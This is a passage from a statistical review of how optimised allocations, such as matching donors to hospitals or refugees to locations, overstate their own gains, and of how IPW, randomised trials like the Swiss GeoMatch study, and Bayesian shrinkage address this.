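*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty for policies that give a fixed number of places to the people with the highest scores. Standard tests are invalid for these policies because whether one person gets a place depends on everybody else's score. The paper uses randomised trial data to derive confidence intervals that are correct in large samples.

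IPW also needs people whose responses are already recorded. A planner may instead want to know the value of the best matching for next month's donors. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* that neither IPW nor augmented IPW applies directly to a new batch of people.

### Errors that survive sample splitting

Model-based evaluation gives precise estimates for any policy, which makes it attractive when IPW is noisy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) argues that planners should not use it even with a good model. The estimate's bias is the average of ŵ − w over the pairings that the new policy picks. A test set of past cases gives the average error over the pairings that the old policy picked, which can be very different.

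If a planner chooses the policy with a model trained on one part of the data and evaluates it with a model trained on another, chance errors no longer make the estimated value too optimistic. But if both models make the same systematic error, the planner will choose pairings that the first model overestimates, and the second model will overestimate them too. Bastani and colleagues construct one example where this error comes from a model with the wrong form and another where it comes from regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise.

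In the first example, the planner chooses a treatment t between 0 and 1, which we can picture as how insistent a notification is. The true response rate rises in a straight line from 0 to a maximum of, say, 10% at t₀, then drops in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. Past treatments were spread evenly at random, and there is unlimited data without noise. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is (1 + t₀)/2 times the maximum, so the highest prediction is at t = 1, where nobody responds:

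| Peak t₀ | Typical error on past cases | Predicted rate at t = 1 | True rate at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 9.5% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 points | 9.95% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 0.18 points | 9.995% | 0% |

The typical error is the root mean squared error. As the peak moves towards 1, the line fits the past cases better, but the overestimate at the chosen treatment gets slightly larger. Splitting the sample changes nothing, because with unlimited data each part gives the same line. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but argue that models with many features have far more rare combinations in which a large error can go unnoticed.

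The second example uses a model of the correct form. People go to location A or B, and the location does not affect their outcomes. Each person's outcome is 10x plus noise, where x is a recorded feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Past assignment was random, but nearly everybody went to B.

The model has one coefficient for x at both locations and an extra one for x at B only. The true values are 10 and 0. Since almost all the data come from B, they show that the two coefficients add up to 10 but reveal little about how to divide it between them. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Splitting the 10 equally gives a penalty of 5² + 5² = 50, compared with 10² = 100 for the true values, so the fitted coefficients are close to 5 and 5. The model is then right about B but predicts only 5x at A:

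| Person | True outcome at A or B | Predicted at A | Predicted at B | Chosen location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | B |
| x = −1 | −10 | −5 | −10 | A |

The policy sends everybody with a negative x to A, where the model overestimates their outcomes. Across the whole population, the predicted gain over sending everybody to B averages about 2.0 per person, but the true gain is zero. A second model trained on separate data would also divide the 10 equally, so it would wrongly confirm the gain.

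These examples show why the usual justifications for model-based evaluation are not sufficient:

- Accuracy is an average over past pairings, so a large error on rare ones hardly affects it.
- Stability shows that a new sample would give similar predictions, which is also true of a systematic error.
- Calibration on past cases does not ensure calibration on the cases that the new policy selects. In the ridge example, the few people at A are too rare to upset the calibration at any level of prediction.
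- Random past assignment removes bias from unrecorded features, but it can still leave some options with very little data.
- Split samples remove only the errors that differ between the two models.

The straight-line example is less convincing about calibration than the ridge example, because a sufficiently detailed calibration check would reveal its error. A prediction of 9.5% when nobody responds violates calibration at that prediction, even if such cases are too rare to affect the average. In the ridge example, the check would have to be done separately for each location to reveal the error.

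Bastani and colleagues also acknowledge that the bias disappears with enough data if the model has the correct form. In their formal result for ridge regression, the bias persists because the share of people at A shrinks as the sample grows. The examples prove that the justifications cannot guarantee a valid estimate, but not that a typical estimate is badly wrong. The bias can even be negative, because the model may understate the gain from a good policy if regularisation makes the options look more alike than they are.

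Bastani and colleagues found large false gains in a synthetic study of refugee placement. Bansak and colleagues replied with inverse probability weighting (IPW) estimates from real placements, which were broadly similar to the model-based estimates.

### How common model-based evaluation is

To see how researchers evaluate their policies, Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 on estimation and optimisation. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of the 875 results and kept 111, which the team read in full. Of these, 55 estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement.

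Of these 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it. To defend their estimates, 25 of the 53 cited the model's accuracy, 19 cited its stability, and seven cited its calibration. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. None of the papers used data from a randomised trial, so they would have had to estimate the past probabilities to use IPW.

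The survey covers one journal and, by design, includes only papers that report an improvement in the abstract. It shows that the practice is common in that literature, but it does not show how much of the reported gains is real.

### Cross-fitting the model but not the policy

Augmented IPW avoids the systematic errors of model-based evaluation, but only if the planner chose the policy without using the evaluation data. When data are scarce, analysts often choose and evaluate the policy on the full dataset, and cross-fit the response model instead of setting evaluation data aside. To cross-fit, they divide the data into parts and predict each person's response with a model trained on the other parts.

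Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this practice on policies that treat the fraction k of people with the highest estimated benefit. The test included eight simulated settings where every policy's true value was known. When the same data were used to choose and evaluate the policy, augmented IPW overestimated the policy's value in all eight, by 6% to 39%. Cross-fitting the response model made the bias 16–36% larger.

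For example, suppose a person with a true response probability of 10% happened to respond to an offer that the old policy made half the time. A policy fitted to these data is more likely to select this person because of the lucky response. If the response model was trained on the same response, it might predict 60%, and the person's term in augmented IPW is 0.6 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.4. A cross-fitted model has not used that response and predicts 10%, so the term is 0.1 + 0.9/0.5 = 1.9. The first model's prediction already includes part of the luck, so the weight multiplies a smaller residual.

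Splitting the data for the policy itself worked much better, with 58–92% less bias than before. Li learned the policy on some parts of the data, evaluated it on the part left out and repeated this for each part. However, this procedure estimates the value of policies learned from part of the data, not of the one policy learned from all of it. In the two settings where Li compared the estimate with the true value of the full-data policy, the error was still 89% and 69% smaller.

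Seven of the eight settings used the same people's features with different simulated outcomes, so the eight results are not independent. In three real randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the kind that response models predict, augmented IPW showed no upward bias, though the true values were known only approximately. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that cross-fitting the model does not remove optimism, but weaker evidence about how much optimism to expect in a notification system.

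### When IPW is too noisy

Suppose the old policy picked one of 100 hospitals at random for each donor, and donors respond to the new policy's choices 4% of the time. Only about one past notification in 100 matches the new policy's choice, so inverse propensity weighting (IPW) needs about 4 million past notifications to estimate the new policy's response rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Sending about 38,400 notifications under the new policy would give the same standard error.

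Facebook could rely on IPW because it had hundreds of millions of donor notifications in a month. A smaller system with 30,000 past notifications would have a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 6%, which is far too wide to detect a gain like the 0.19 points in Facebook's randomised test. Bastani and colleagues consider such "medium data" the most dangerous case, because there are enough data to fit a model that looks reliable but not enough to detect its errors with IPW.

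The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the old and new policies match, as well as on the number of records. In Li's benchmark, with the most sharply targeted past policies, IPW was off by more than 10% in 8% of cases when the old policy had used the same scores as the new one, and in 32% when it had used unrelated scores. Analysts can check for this problem using the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. It is (Σ weights)² / Σ weights², or about 327 for the 510 matching donors in the earlier example. It helped identify which past datasets were risky, but was little help in deciding which of several policies to trust on a single dataset.

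Estimating the past probabilities instead of recording them harmed IPW's accuracy even more. The share of cases in which IPW was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, while augmented IPW was almost unaffected. Li notes that the simulated past policies were unusually hard to estimate. With the crudest estimate, which gave everybody the same probability of treatment, a high effective sample size indicated a larger error.

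Planners can reduce the noise by capping the largest weights or grouping options together, if they accept some bias. Bansak and colleagues, for instance, pool locations that received less than 1% of past placements. The new policy chooses only the pool, and a lottery picks the location within it. This changes the policy as well as the estimate, but an agency could use the changed policy.

Another approach is to use a more frequent outcome that comes before the response. On the job platform that Hayashi and colleagues study, a company decides whether to message a recommended candidate, who then decides whether to reply. They apply IPW to the messages and model the replies. If 10% of recommendations lead to a message and 10% of messages get a reply, only 1% of recommendations succeed. Using a correct predicted reply rate instead of the observed replies then reduces the variance about tenfold.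 The estimates were more accurate than the standard ones in simulations and on the platform's test data, but errors in the reply model can still bias them.

If the old policy could never have made some of the new policy's pairings, a planner can still calculate bounds on the new policy's response rate. Suppose a fifth of the new policy's pairings could not have occurred before, and the other four fifths have a response rate of 4%. The overall rate then lies between 3.2%, if nobody in that fifth responds, and 23.2%, if everybody does. These bounds need no assumptions about the missing responses, but they are too wide to be useful when responses are rare.

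Saveski and colleagues found that, at a workshop with 95 papers, giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work would have raised reviewers' self-reported expertise, even under the widest bounds. At a conference with 8,450 papers, the same bounds were too wide to be informative. The researchers narrowed them by assuming that if one reviewer-paper pair scores at least as high as another on every measure, its review is at least as good. This held in 76% of the comparisons they could make between observed pairs at the conference, so the narrower bounds rest on an assumption that is only approximately true.

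Planners can also make future evaluations easier by choosing policies whose gains are simpler to verify, or by adding some randomness to the current allocation and recording the probability of each assignment. The conference had capped the probability of assigning any reviewer to a given paper at 52%. Saveski and colleagues estimated that this cap, which created the randomness their evaluation needed, lowered reviewers' expertise only slightly.

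## Predicted and measured gains in refugee placement

Refugee placement is a rare case in which researchers have published predicted gains, a critique of those predictions and a randomised trial. Two research groups built systems that recommend where to settle each refugee family. Using past records, they estimated that following the recommendations would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues then showed that this kind of estimate can be large even when no gain is possible. A trial in Switzerland has since found a positive effect, but much smaller than the original Swiss forecast.

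### How predicted employment becomes an edge weight

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) introduced the system now called GeoMatch. It fits a separate model for each location, using boosted decision trees, to predict a refugee's chance of having a job there from features such as country of origin, language skills, age and gender. Agencies place whole families, or cases, together, so GeoMatch combines the members' predictions into one edge weight for each case and location. It then solves a minimum-cost flow problem to find the allocation with the highest total weight.

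In 2018 the weight was the probability that at least one family member finds work, assuming that the members' chances are independent. Other rules are possible, and they can disagree about where a family should go. Suppose the two adults in a family have these predicted chances of employment:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First adult | 60% | 35% |
| Second adult | 0% | 35% |
| At least one employed | 60% | 58% |
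| Expected number employed | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean chance per adult | 30% | 35% |

The first rule favours location 1 and the other two favour location 2. The expected number also gives large families more influence on the allocation than the mean does, because each extra adult adds to the family's weight.

Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, maximise the expected number of refugees who find work. Their system, Annie MOORE, has recommended placements to the American resettlement agency HIAS since May 2018. It limits how many refugees each local partner can take. It can also account for limits on school places, housing and language classes, and exclude partners that cannot support a family's language or a single parent. These constraints make the problem harder than an ordinary assignment problem, but a year of HIAS cases is small enough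 that a laptop can find an exact solution in under 30 seconds.

GeoMatch sends each location as many cases as it actually received, so it cannot raise employment by moving more people to places with plenty of jobs. Most of any gain has to come from interactions between person and place, where some people benefit more than others from a particular location. French-speaking African refugees, for example, benefit more from a French-speaking Swiss canton than from a German-speaking one. There is much less data for estimating these interactions than for estimating the average employment rate of a location or a nationality.

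### The backtests

Both groups estimated their gains by backtesting. They trained a model on earlier arrivals, used it to reallocate later arrivals on paper, and relied on model-based evaluation with the same model to value the new placements. These are the main results, with one typical scenario for HIAS:

| System and country | Outcome | Refugees reallocated | Employment before | Predicted employment | Relative gain |
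|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMatch, United States | Job after 90 days | 919 | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| GeoMatch, Switzerland | Job at end of third calendar year | 888 | 15% | 26% | 73% |
| Annie MOORE, United States | Job within 90 days | 498 | 32% | 42% | 32% |

Ahani and colleagues report gains of 22% to 38%, depending on the constraints. That range excludes their strictest feasible scenarios, which required an average of at least three people per case at each location. In those scenarios, the gain was only 7% to 12%, and the algorithm left almost a quarter of the cases unplaced. Without a minimum average, it sent many single people to three locations with good job prospects. Part of the predicted gain therefore seems to come from filling places in strong labour markets with working-age adults instead of families with children.

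A backtest of this kind can hardly show a loss, because the algorithm maximises the predicted total and could have kept the actual placement if that placement met the constraints. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) argue that the algorithm may in fact do worse than the policy it replaces for some groups of refugees. They propose modifying the predictions to prevent this, and in simulations their method made harmful placements less likely.

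HIAS supplied little data for estimating interactions. The training set had 2,486 refugees, and only seven of the 20 locations had received at least 200 of them, so Ahani and colleagues grouped the other 13 together. They used a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets many to zero. The model predicted that 158 people would be employed in the test year and 159 were, but this comparison checks only the average prediction over past placements.

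The researchers also tested whether uncertainty in the predictions had inflated the gains. They drew new training sets at random from the original, a method called bootstrapping, then refitted the model and re-evaluated the same allocation. Expected employment stayed within 2% of the original figure in almost all scenarios, so they concluded that uncertainty had not inflated the gains.

The backtests also allocated a whole quarter's or year's arrivals at once, which gave the algorithm an advantage that a working system lacks. Annie MOORE originally maximised predicted employment for each batch separately. According to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021), this probably wastes places that later arrivals could use better. Ahani and colleagues found smaller gains when they divided the year into shorter periods, but still presented the gains as substantial. So did Bansak and colleagues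 in the 2018 GeoMatch paper, although they said that a randomised trial should ideally follow.

### A test in which no policy could help

Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American data in which placement could not affect total employment. They gave each refugee a personal score and each location a score of its own, both between 0 and 1, and set the chance of employment to the average of the two. Suppose two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations with one place each have scores of 0.5 and 0.3:

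| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 55% | 45% |
| Refugee B | 35% | 25% |

Either matching gives 0.80 expected jobs. For any number of people, every matching gives the same expected total if every location is full, because each matching uses every personal score and every place exactly once.

The researchers matched the simulation to the published statistics of the GeoMatch study. They drew each refugee's characteristics from the reported distributions and assigned past refugees at random to 43 locations in the reported proportions. They then trained models on 33,000 refugees, reallocated 1,000 others and evaluated the result, repeating the reallocation 250 times with new refugees. They tried boosted trees like GeoMatch's, a LASSO regression like that of Ahani and colleagues, and "honest" random forests, which use separate data to choose each tree's questions and to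 estimate its predictions.

All three models predicted gains on average. The boosted trees predicted a gain of around 60%, even though the models were fairly accurate and well calibrated on test data. The other two predicted smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that they are safer, because under other settings their bias was larger than the boosted trees'. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) was right on average but too noisy to be useful.

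Moderate prediction errors can produce a false gain of 60%. Suppose the locations are equal in size, every refugee has a 34% chance of employment at every location, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The highest of a refugee's 43 predictions will then average about 54%, almost 60% above the true chance. Estimating an employment rate from 28 refugees would give an error of the same size. The training data had an average of about 770 refugees per location, but a model that fits interactions divides them into much smaller groups.

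The researchers also repeated the bootstrap check. With LASSO, the false gain was at least as large under models trained on resampled data as under the original model. With boosted trees it was smaller but still large, and with honest forests it mostly disappeared, though in other simulations the forests' estimates were sometimes much too high and sometimes much too low. A bootstrap sample contains only people from the original data, about 63% of them on average. If the few Somali refugees sent to one city happened to do well, most of them will be in the new sample too. Like sample splitting, resampling leaves systematic errors in place. Ahani and colleagues' check therefore cannot rule out inflated gains.

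Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not show that the real gains were false. It has no interactions by design, whereas real refugees do differ in where they fare best. Its boosted trees also may not have behaved like the original ones. They predicted a 60% gain from noise alone, while GeoMatch predicted only 41% from real data that contained noise and presumably some true interactions. The original model was probably less noisy, so we cannot estimate the true gain by subtracting the simulated gain from the reported one.

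### Estimates from real placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the developers of both systems before publishing it. In May 2026, Bansak and colleagues replied with inverse probability weighted (IPW) and augmented IPW estimates for GeoMatch. They treated each location's share of past placements as a refugee's probability of being sent there, because the agency had placed refugees without regard to their expected employment.

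They first applied this to the exact predictions and assignments of the 2018 study, pooling four quarters of arrivals. They then used newer data with a different type of model, Bayesian additive regression trees, and reallocated people both all at once and in order of arrival. For the second method they used the algorithm from *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024). These are the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, over employment rates of about 34%:

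| Data and allocation | Model-based | Augmented IPW | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Newer, all at once | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Newer, in order of arrival | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| Newer, all at once, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
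| Newer, in order of arrival, pooled | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |

All the estimates are positive, and the model-based ones are not consistently higher than the others. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the simulation, that the whole gain is an illusion. The intervals are too wide to support the stronger conclusion of Bansak and colleagues, that optimism did not drive the original result. If the true gain on the original data were 6.6 points, half of what the model predicted, the augmented estimate would be only 0.4 standard errors too high and the IPW estimate one standard error too high, and neither error would be surprising.

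Pooling the small locations moved both intervals for the original data above zero, mainly because the estimates rose. The augmented estimate went from 9.6 to 14.6 points, while its interval became only slightly narrower. If the estimate had stayed at 9.6, the new interval would still have included zero. The increase is probably noise, since pooling makes the algorithm less selective and, if anything, should lower the true gain.

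The newer data show a similar anomaly. Allocating everybody at once should usually be better than deciding in order of arrival, and the model-based estimates are consistent with this. But the other estimates are 3 to 9 points higher for the allocation in order of arrival. The table's rows are also not independent evidence, because they share many of the same refugees and outcomes.

The reply includes another version of augmented IPW, which replaces the past probabilities with the share of people recommended for each location who had gone there. This removes some chance variation, and the resulting intervals exclude zero in every setting. The estimated gain on the original data is 10.8 points (1.1 to 20.6). The researchers also estimated past probabilities from refugees' characteristics, in case placement officers had taken these into account. With these estimates, the IPW interval for the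 original data just excluded zero, but the augmented IPW interval still included it.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have led their models to understate the interactions, which would offset some of the optimism. The Bayesian model's predictions are also less prone to optimism if its prior assumptions are reasonable. But the reply tests neither explanation. It also covers only GeoMatch in the United States, and does not show how much of the gains that Ahani and colleagues reported for HIAS would remain under the same check.

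### The Swiss trial

The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind GeoMatch, announced the Swiss test in May 2018. The trial began in January 2020 and enrolled cases until June 2023. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) reported the results in September 2026 in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*.

Switzerland distributes asylum seekers across its 26 cantons roughly in proportion to population, so Zurich takes 17.9% of them and Appenzell Innerrhoden 0.2%. It also keeps the main nationalities balanced across cantons. For each case in the trial, a computer randomly chose whether to recommend the canton GeoMatch suggested or a random canton with a free place, which is similar to the usual procedure. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation they had received. Officers could override the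 recommendations but followed about 97% of them.

The researchers divided the places into two identical sets of quotas, one for each group, so a refugee in the GeoMatch group could not take a place from somebody in the comparison group, and nearly the same share of each group's cases went to each canton. Any effect therefore had to come from which refugees went to which canton, not from sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

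This version of GeoMatch used a separate model for each canton to predict the share of the first three years that a refugee would spend employed. The edge weight was the mean prediction for the adults in a case. The Swiss register does not record education, work experience or knowledge of the local language, so the models relied on a few features such as age, nationality and native language. Because cases arrived one at a time, the system used a rule from *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (Bansak and Paulson, 2020). The rule simulates future arrivals and picks the canton that least disrupts the best allocation for them. In Bansak and Paulson's own backtests, it came close to the best possible predicted employment.

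The main outcome was the share of months in employment over three years, averaged over the adults in each case. The groups differ only in which recommendation they received, whether or not the officers followed it:

| Cases placed in | Number of cases | Comparison group | Effect of GeoMatch, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
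| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 22.0% | +2.7 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |

An increase of 2.2 points is about 0.8 extra months of work over three years, a relative gain of 10%. The interval only just excludes zero. If we weight adults equally instead of cases, the effect is 2.0 points, with an interval of −0.1 to 4.0, which includes zero. The evidence for a positive effect is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

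The difference between the groups grew over time. In the last month of the third year, at least one adult was in work in 47.7% of comparison cases, and GeoMatch raised this by 5.2 percentage points (1.1 to 9.2). GeoMatch also made it more likely that someone in the case held one job for at least six months. The researchers had not specified either of these outcomes in advance. The estimated effect on the planned secondary outcome, whether anyone in the case worked at all during the three years, was 2.3 points, and the interval included zero.

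GeoMatch would cover its running cost if it raised the share of months in employment by just 0.07 percentage points. The researchers assume that this cost is 50 Swiss francs per adult and that each extra month of employment is worth 1,950 francs to the government. They leave out the cost of developing the system.

### When the labour market changed

The effect was close to zero for cases placed in 2020 and 2021 (an implied estimate of about −0.7 points) and 4.6 points larger for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The researchers attribute the difference to COVID-19. The system was trained on data from refugees who arrived before the pandemic, many of whom found their first jobs in restaurants and hotels. Pandemic restrictions covered an average of 81% of the first two years for people placed in 2020, compared with less than 1% for people placed from 2022 onwards. Statisticians call such a change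 between the training data and the cases a model is used on distribution shift.

To look for this shift, the researchers ranked the 26 cantons for each refugee by predicted employment. GeoMatch sent people to cantons near the top of their rankings throughout, as intended. But among people placed in 2020 and 2021, employment was no higher for those sent to cantons at the top of their rankings than for those sent to cantons in the upper middle. Among people placed later, employment rose steadily with the canton's rank. In the first two years, therefore, the algorithm's highest predictions did not identify the best cantons.

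This fits the pandemic explanation but does not prove it. A canton with many jobs ranks high for almost everybody, so part of the relationship between rank and employment reflects differences between cantons, which the quotas prevented GeoMatch from exploiting. The team also retrained the models roughly every quarter, so later cases had models based on more data as well as a more normal labour market. The analysis plan included a warning that the pandemic could weaken the predictions, but no comparison of early and late cases. The p-value for the difference between those cases is 0.04 when adjusted for refugees' characteristics and 0.07 when unadjusted, so chance could account for some of the difference.

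A planner would have had trouble noticing the problem at the time. The system optimised employment over three years, so the team could not see the full outcomes of people placed in January 2020 until 2023. Using early employment as a substitute might have revealed the change sooner, but the deployed version did not do this.

### The trial against the forecasts

The supplement to the trial compares its results with the 2018 backtest, which predicted that GeoMatch would raise employment at the end of the third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points. The closest measure in the trial is the share of individual adults in work in the 36th month. GeoMatch raised this share by 4.6 points from 44.8%, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5 points. Bansak and colleagues describe this as roughly half of the predicted gain, and even the upper end of the interval is below 11 points.

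The gap is much wider in relative terms, at 10% against 73%, mostly because the baselines differ. Refugees in the trial were about three times as likely to be in work after three years as those in the backtest, so a gain of 11 points would have been only a 25% increase.

The trial tested a more restricted system than the backtest, so we cannot treat the missing 6 points as a measure of optimism. The backtest had no nationality quotas, so it could send more members of a group to cantons where they had compatriots or spoke the language. It also had more predictors and allocated a whole year's arrivals at once, whereas in the trial GeoMatch had to place cases as they came and could use only half of the available places. Some of these differences reduce the true gain, while others, such as having fewer predictors, might also reduce the optimism, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

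A fairer comparison uses predictions for the placements made in the trial. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted that the GeoMatch group would spend 3.0 points more of their time in employment than the comparison group. The measured difference was 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7. The model does not appear to have overpredicted the gain, but the true gain could be little more than a third of the forecast or over twice as large. The model also predicted a gain for cases placed in 2020 and 2021, but they showed none. This comparison excludes those years, which a planner relying on the forecasts in 2020 could not have known to do.

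The trial shows that an algorithm that uses predicted employment as edge weights can place refugees better than the usual procedure does, even when every canton receives the same number of people. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues showed that a backtest could not establish this, and the replies based on past placements were too imprecise to do so.

The Swiss result does not confirm the American forecasts of 22% to 41%. The American forecasts were for employment after 90 days and involved different refugees, locations and constraints. The American GeoMatch models also used data on education and English that the Swiss models lacked. Bansak and colleagues expect larger gains from richer data and looser constraints. They may well be right, but both changes also give the algorithm more chances to select pairings whose employment probabilities are overestimated, so the forecast could become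 less reliable even as the true gain grows.

The trial also doesn't show what would happen if a country placed all its refugees this way. The separate quotas kept the two groups from competing for places, but not for jobs. If some people in the GeoMatch group took jobs that people in the comparison group would otherwise have had, the trial overstated the gain in total employment. This effect was probably small, because the 2,000 cases were spread over three and a half years and 26 cantons, but it could matter more at full scale.

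GeoMatch's developers also evaluated it. Several features of the trial limit how much this could have affected the main result. Random assignment was automatic, officers and refugees did not know the source of a recommendation, and employment data came from government registers. The researchers received no payment from the Swiss government. They registered their plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received the linked employment data. These safeguards apply less to the larger effect in the later cases, because the researchers had not planned that comparison. An independent trial in another country would be the best test of whether the gain of about 4 points is typical when conditions are stable.

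## Correcting the predictions before optimising

Correcting the predicted weights before running the same algorithm can improve both the allocation and the forecast, whereas subtracting the estimated optimism from the forecast changes only the forecast. Shrinkage corrects the weights by pulling each estimate towards a group average, more strongly when the estimate rests on less data. Calibration aimed at the decision adjusts the predictions until they are right on average for the pairs that the algorithm picks.

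### Shrinkage with a known prior

Suppose a planner knows how response rates vary across hospitals before looking at any one hospital's record. This knowledge is called a prior distribution. Bayes' rule combines it with a hospital's record to give a posterior distribution for that hospital's response rate, and the mean of the posterior is the corrected estimate.

For response rates, a convenient prior acts like extra data. A prior worth 4 responses in 100 notifications has a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. To get the posterior mean, we add the 4 and the 100 to the hospital's own counts:

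| Hospital's record | Raw rate | Record plus prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | 7.0% | 11 in 200 | 5.5% |
| 600 in 10,000 | 6.0% | 604 in 10,100 | 5.98% |

The estimate from the short record falls halfway to the average, the estimate from the long record barely changes, and their order reverses. An algorithm that maximises total weight now favours the hospital with the long record.

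This corrects for the unequal noise in the earlier example, where the best hospital had 10,000 past notifications and the nine others had 100 each. Choosing the highest raw rate found the best hospital about 12% of the time. Adding 4 responses in 100 notifications to every record raises this to about 50%. Adding 80 responses in 2,000 notifications instead raises it to nearly 100%, because this stronger prior better reflects how little the true rates differ (5.5% for the best hospital and 4% for the rest).

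Posterior means also remove the optimism. Write D for all the data the planner has, and let each weight be its posterior mean, ŵᵢⱼ = E[wᵢⱼ | D]. The chosen allocation x̂ depends only on D, so once we know D it is fixed, and

E[V(x̂) | D] = Σ E[wᵢⱼ | D] x̂ᵢⱼ = Σ ŵᵢⱼ x̂ᵢⱼ = V̂(x̂).

The expected true value equals the estimated value for every dataset, so expected optimism is zero. This holds for any method of choosing x̂, including the Hungarian method, a greedy rule and choice by hand, provided that the choice uses only D. Since V̂ is the expected true value of every feasible allocation, no rule using the same data can achieve a higher expected true value than maximising V̂.

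This doesn't contradict the earlier inequality, under which the chosen allocation's estimated value tends to be too high. That inequality requires unbiased estimates, and posterior means are biased for any particular hospital. With 100 notifications and the prior above, a hospital with a true rate of 8% gets an estimate of 6% on average. These errors cancel only when averaged across hospitals with both high and low true rates.

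Suppose ten hospitals have true rates drawn from this prior, and each has 100 notifications. Under a normal approximation, the highest raw rate averages about 8.4%, but the hospital with that rate has a true rate of 6.2% on average. The highest posterior mean also averages 6.2%. Because all ten hospitals have the same number of notifications, shrinkage corrects the forecast here without changing which hospital is chosen.

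The condition that D contains everything used in the choice is easy to break. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations in product experiments at Meta. Correct posteriors need no further adjustment when a company tests many different changes and launches the promising ones, but they do when it tests one change several times and estimates the effect from only the tests that passed. A planner who dropped a hospital's bad months from its record would need the same kind of adjustment.

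### Estimating the prior from the data

Planners seldom know the prior, but they usually have many hospitals, and can estimate from them how much true rates vary. This is empirical Bayes. Berman and colleagues use a common version for experiments, in which each corrected estimate is

α × (own estimate) + (1 − α) × (overall average), with α = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the estimate's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across options. The planner has to work out τ indirectly, because the raw estimates vary more than the true values do. If raw rates, each based on 100 notifications, have a standard deviation of 2.8 points across options, and chance alone would produce 2.0, then τ is about √(2.8² − 2.0²) = 2.0 points. That gives an α of about one half and lowers a raw rate from 7% to 5.5%, the same result as the prior worth 4 in 100 gave.

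With few options, the estimate of τ is poor. For the ten hospitals in this example, a range of one standard error either side of the estimated τ² runs from almost zero to almost double the estimate. The planner could reasonably conclude that the hospitals don't differ at all, or that the raw rates need only mild correction. Berman and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation, along with its tendency to underestimate an option that is far better than the rest.

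A hierarchical model gives groups of options their own averages and estimates these together with the individual rates. Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis in their original remedy. The choice of groups matters when records are short. Suppose a new hospital has 7 responses in 100, and rural hospitals average 6% while city hospitals average 3%. With priors worth 100 notifications, its estimate is 6.5% if it counts as rural and 5.0% if it counts as a city hospital. A fully Bayesian version also carries the uncertainty about τ and the group averages into the final estimates, but needs more computing.

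### What a wrong prior does

The proof that posterior means have no optimism holds for any prior, provided that the true weights vary as the prior describes. It does not show that the planner's prior meets this condition, and the effects of a wrong prior depend on how it is wrong.

A prior that is too spread out removes only part of the optimism. If all ten hospitals have a true rate of 4%, the highest raw rate averages 7.2%, and the prior equivalent to 4 responses in 100 lowers it only to 5.6%. A prior that is too narrow can make the planner choose the worse hospital. With a prior equivalent to 80 responses in 2,000, a hospital with 8 responses in 100 gets an estimate of 4.2%, below the 4.4% of a hospital with 450 in 10,000. If the raw rates are correct, the planner passes over a hospital where donors are almost twice as likely to respond.

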